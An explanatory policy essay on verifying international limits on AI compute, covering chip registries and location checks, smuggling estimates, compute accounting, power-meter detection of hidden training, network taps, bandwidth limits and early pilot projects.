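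The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March is a fairly weak basis for verification. Rehman, a blogger without legal training who quotes the bill at length, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department could choose between several methods, including "periodic" audits and checks that estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply. The bill does not require audits to be random. The first rules would take effect up to a year after enactment, and stronger mechanisms might take four years. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but would not have to. Rehman argues that it should, because the record could later help to verify a treaty.

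Nvidia is introducing chip-location checks before the law requires them. On November 30, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and reply times. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia will also send inspectors for on-site checks (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), but Voltgrid News notes that the company has given no start date for the software requirement.

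The table compares this with what Scher and Thiergart expected when they first published their report in November 2024.

| Method | Estimate in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | Less than a year to set up | No international registry; the US bill makes a record of exports optional |
| Inspections of data centers | Technically possible at once | No agreement between states; Nvidia plans checks on customers |
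| Location reports secure against a state | At least two years, then more than a year for new chips to replace most old ones | Location software in use, but keys still not secure enough |

The two years have passed, and companies now have the easy half of the technology. The delay shown in the first two rows of the table is entirely political.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is a good guide to what the easy half can do. It compares location methods by accuracy, security and how well regulators can verify and repeat them, and it favors reply times backed by physical inspections. CSET expects the system to be expensive but feasible, and to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. To avoid conflicts of interest, it wants a certified third party to run the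 servers. For a moratorium, China would have to trust that party as well, and it has shown no sign so far of trusting the American effort. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections to the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the defense bill.

### The chips outside the count

Any registry would start with a large gap because millions of AI chips have already been sold without being registered, including the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. New export rules don't cover these chips. Owners could install location software on some of them or fit a secure processor alongside, but only if inspectors find the chips first. The US measures also leave out the chips in American data centers, the ones a Chinese inspector would most want to see.

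Smuggling adds to the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in the Senate on December 3 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. Nobody knows how many, but Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Single deals can be large enough to matter. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If all of them were H100s, they could pass the MIRI draft's upper limit in a day and a half.

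US officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, but buyers in China look for the devices and remove them, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. These buyers could presumably also stop a smuggled chip from responding to a landmark server. Still, if 5,000 chips in Malaysia stopped responding in the same month, the United States would not know where they had gone, but it could send someone to look and add 5,000 to its estimate of the chips a rival might be hiding. A state that relies on MAIM could use such an estimate without its rival's consent, but the estimate would cover only chips its own companies had made.

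China's own chips will probably be the largest part of the problem, and outsiders disagree about how many there are. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of a single model in 2026. Huawei's Chinese manufacturer uses older lithography machines, so controls on the newest ones have not stopped production. The MATCH Act, another measure headed for the defense bill, would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment more widely. That may slow Chinese production, but it would not let anyone count the chips. Inspectors would need to work inside Chinese factories to get an accurate count, and China is unlikely to agree to that unless Chinese inspectors could do the same at the factories that supply the United States.

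### How small a cluster matters?

The number of chips that inspectors must be able to detect keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium is stable because the physics of a bomb does not change. Suppose the smallest hidden cluster worth worrying about this year is 10,000 H100s. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, about 3,300 would be enough next year, 1,100 the year after, and 370 the year after that. If a government has declared a million chips, inspectors would need about 300 checks this year and about 8,100 three years from now to have the same chance of noticing that enough chips for such a cluster were missing.

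The definition of an AI chip would also have to widen. MIRI considers most ordinary processors, and most GPUs made for uses outside data centers, too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects that states will eventually have to revise the definition. A registry that included gaming computers would be nearly unworkable. This is a strong reason for the MIRI draft's ban on algorithm research, even though the ban is very hard to verify.

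Distributed training makes small clusters matter sooner. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange results after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges, so ordinary long-distance links may be enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could then carry out a large training run together. They expect that a government breaking an agreement would use this approach to stay hidden, even if it was less efficient.

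Tracking chips rather than buildings solves part of this problem. If 10,000 registered chips go missing, the count falls by the same amount whether they are in one warehouse or hundreds of offices. Exemptions for small owners are the weak point. Under the MIRI draft's 16-chip cap, 625 unmonitored clusters could hold 10,000 chips. Private owners would struggle to coordinate that many clusters, but a government could do it much more easily. The registry would therefore have to include exempt clusters, or the agreement would at least have to limit how many each country may have.

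## Can inspectors tell what the counted chips are doing?

Inspectors with a complete registry would know how many chips a country has, but not what the chips are doing. No government would let a rival watch every operation, since that would reveal its companies' models and its own military work. Most proposals therefore rely on compute accounting, which only requires showing that the declared work is real and that it leaves too little computing capacity for a violation.

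### Adding up the work

As Baker and colleagues describe it, compute accounting comes down to four steps:

1. The operator declares what each cluster did and keeps the code, data and intermediate results.
2. Inspectors repeat a random sample of the work on machines they trust, to confirm that it took place as declared. This is partial re-execution.
3. They estimate how much computation the cluster could have done in that time.
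4. They subtract the confirmed work. Whatever is left is the most that the operator could have hidden.

For the third step, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula:

computation = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilization it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s running at that rate for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors confirm 95% of this, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP remains unconfirmed. That is under the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10²⁴, but the unconfirmed FLOP from two such sites could together exceed it.

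| Share confirmed | Left over at one site in 30 days | Time for the leftovers to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 95% | 5 × 10²³ | 2 months |
| 99% | 10²³ | 9½ months |
| 99.9% | 10²² | 8 years |

A cheater could get more computation than the table suggests. With 8-bit arithmetic, at the speed assumed in earlier sections, the unexplained 5% would yield 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a single site would be enough. Compute accounting therefore works much better for high limits than for low ones. Baker and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring chips from outside only where a small undeclared fraction would not be a major concern.

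Utilization is difficult to estimate because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the skill of the engineers. Inspectors have to assume a high figure, because an operator that ran its declared work faster than they expected could secretly use the spare time for other work. But this makes honest operators look suspicious. If inspectors assume 50% and an operator achieves 40%, its declared work will seem to account for only 80% of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such an operator become more efficient, which would also lower its electricity bill.

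### Repeating a sample

During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector can choose two neighboring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the inspector reruns a random sample of prompts. The sample can be small, for the same reason as when inspectors count chips.

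A matching result is good evidence only if faking the record would be harder than doing the work. Researchers have found several ways to fake training records, and Baker and colleagues collect possible defenses. Training could start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order, so that the operator cannot arrange the outcome beforehand. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on, since memorization is strongest for recent data. These defenses have been tested only to a limited extent, and a random data order does not suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes. An operator could also pad its declaration with useless calculations that it never ran, which would make its chips look busier than they were.

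Even honest records can be hard to check, because chips can give slightly different results each time they run the same program. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without leaving room for cheating. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove the randomness from inference with little overhead, but inspectors may have to model it statistically for training.

The re-run also needs the operator's most valuable secrets, including the weights and training data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, proposes a neutral data center that both sides build and guard, where the secrets could be used but only a verdict could leave. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller cluster in which the inspecting side supplies and runs the machines while the operator controls everything that leaves the room.

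### Security features inside the chip

Inspectors also need evidence the operator cannot tamper with. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could supply it: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters.

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with the chip's private key. This could certify, for instance, that a model came from particular code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run tests on a model without seeing it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In principle, this layer offers the clearest view of what a chip did and reveals the fewest secrets to inspectors.

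As with location checks, the security is probably too weak to stop a state. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust Nvidia's chip designs, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Inspectors can compare a chip with its blueprint by stripping it layer by layer under a microscope, but this destroys the chip, so they could check only a sample.

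CNAS (2024) distinguishes tamper-proof chips from tamper-evident ones, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark. Tamper-evident chips may be secure enough if inspectors can visit occasionally to look for marks. A chip that nobody will inspect again needs much stronger protection.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Owners could add taps to existing data centers, and engineers could design the taps for security rather than speed. But the traffic may contain code, model weights and customers' messages, so it would have to be analyzed on a cluster that both sides trust.

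A tap on the traffic between servers could store only a sample, because that traffic can reach about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are even faster, and their makers would have to redesign them before anyone could tap them. The hardest problem is interpreting the traffic. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use intercepted traffic to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

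*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids some of this by placing the tap where the data center connects to the outside world. The device computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Changing even one character of the data would change its hash, so the operator could not secretly rewrite its records. The device also scrambles the timing of messages and some of their technical labels, because an operator could hide information in either.

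This makes it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but it does not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from leaving with a storage drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

FlexHEG, the tamper-proof processor that could also protect a chip's key, would go further and block forbidden work. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding it to AI chips, where it would check each job against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a license requirement. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) adds that governments should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. They would need to do so often if better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability.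 But whoever controlled the updates could also switch off a rival's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs that anyone could build.

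### Power meters

A chip's power use changes with its work, and training has a recognizable rhythm because the model's weights change at every step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tried to disguise training as inference. For three of the four disguises, a detector built without examples of that disguise still caught at least 99% of the training.

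Chips also report their own power use through software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% accuracy using these readings in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, but one disguise cut detection to 43%. A dishonest operator could also falsify the readings. Readings from a separate probe are harder to fake, but someone has to install the probe inside the data center, so it would be little use to a state practicing MAIM from outside.

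In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reversed the usual method by training a detector only on permitted work and flagging anything that didn't match. This approach doesn't require predicting how an operator might cheat. On one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched briefly from declared inference to training, typically within three seconds.

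The detector raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but inspectors would still need to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief anomalies. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater did not adapt its tactics to the detector.

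The method's main weakness is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson used 28 minutes of recordings to set the alarm threshold, and found that adding 90 seconds of training to them made the detector miss one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to see the code while making the recordings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limits on contact with their own government, to keep them from passing on secrets.

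Compute accounting also requires estimating how much work each chip did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden, given a record of power use. The relationship between power and computation is complicated because the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of arithmetic, memory use and temperature. According to Baker and colleagues, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. At the 10,000-chip site above, a 1–2% error would amount to 1–2 × 10²³ FLOP a month.

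Power readings reveal much less of a company's confidential information than network traffic does, so operators may accept them more easily. But precise accounting could require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

### Keeping chips apart

Inspectors could also require data centers to connect their chips in a way that makes large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a chatbot mostly receive and send text. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND discussed manufacturing chips in a "fixed set" that could communicate at high speed only with one another. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for existing chips. Operators would divide their chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would check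 the cables and install cameras, but they would not need to see any code, data or weights.

Suppose several pods are training a model with 100 billion parameters. After each step, which takes a few seconds, every pod must send an update of about 200 GB. Over a 1 gigabit per second link, sending the update takes 200 × 8 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that text traffic for a pod of 128 chips uses less than 1 megabit per second, so the same link would not slow a chatbot.

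Low-communication training, which lets scattered sites train one model, removes most of this margin. If pods exchange updates only every 100 steps or so and compress each one to about a hundredth of its size, traffic might fall 10,000-fold. Each exchange in the example would then take 16 seconds, about once every ten minutes, so the 1-gigabit limit would barely slow training. For Llama 3.1, the ratio of training traffic to text traffic would fall from 1.5 million to about 150, based on Scher and Thiergart's figures.

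They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, at which each exchange would take more than four hours. This would be a real obstacle, but it would also inconvenience honest operators. Loading Llama 3.1 onto a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allowed fast transfers every couple of days. Operators would also have to stop generating images and video on many pods.

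*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the long-term value of bandwidth limits is increasingly questionable. Scher and Thiergart doubt that training across pods will ever need as little bandwidth as sending text. Even if they are right, the limits have two weaknesses. A pod can train a model without any outside link, and at the speed assumed in earlier sections, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Developers can also train models on text written by other models, and producing that text is inference, which the limits are meant to allow. Bandwidth limits could still stop very large training runs, but a moratorium with a training compute limit as low as MIRI's would need much smaller pods or other checks on each pod.

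### The first pilots

Much of this equipment has not been built, but two companies were testing parts of it in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The system uses DiFR, which checks a model's outputs by generating them again. Amodo is also working on power analysis, and it hosted the H200 in Kimpson's experiment.

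Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field needs this kind of testing most, because a method that has detected only its inventors' own attempts to evade it may not detect a state's. Amodo reports no results from either pilot. Even if the equipment works on a few racks, it may not work across a data center with 100,000 chips.

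### Who can trust the devices?

A monitoring device has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. The inspecting side worries that the operator will make the device give false readings, and the operator worries that inspectors will use it to spy on or sabotage the data center. For this reason, Harack and colleagues prefer simple devices outside the chip, which both countries could examine or build together. Older factories could make them if necessary, because a network monitor doesn't need the most advanced circuits. They think these devices might take only months to design and install, while adding new features to AI chips might take several years.

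Cankaya and colleagues propose that each side trust only its own processors and check the other's output. Splitters in the optical cables would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the inspecting side, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving. A splitter is a passive piece of glass with no software to corrupt, and both sides can inspect it.

AI systems are good at finding security flaws, which makes it more important to keep the device simple. A government could have an AI system study a copy for months, then exploit a flaw only once the government was sure the attack would work. The designers could run the same search before installing the device, and AI could also help them prove mathematically that its software does only what it should. Such proofs are easier for small programs. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions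 of lines of code, while some programs for keeping jobs on a computer separate have only tens of thousands. AI therefore probably strengthens the case for small, replaceable devices over security features in chips already in use, where hardware flaws may be permanent.

Both countries would also need to take part in the research, since neither is likely to trust equipment that the other developed alone. Chinese and Western researchers made some progress on this by writing *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* together (Shih, Song et al. 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. The paper covers verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how to develop mechanisms that both countries would trust, but it doesn't commit either government to anything. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable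 ones will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

In the most hopeful estimate, Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They already assume that distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly and militaries insist on secrecy. They also assume that governments want verification enough to pay for it and allow it in their data centers. They expect AI computation to remain "largely unverifiable" without that political will.
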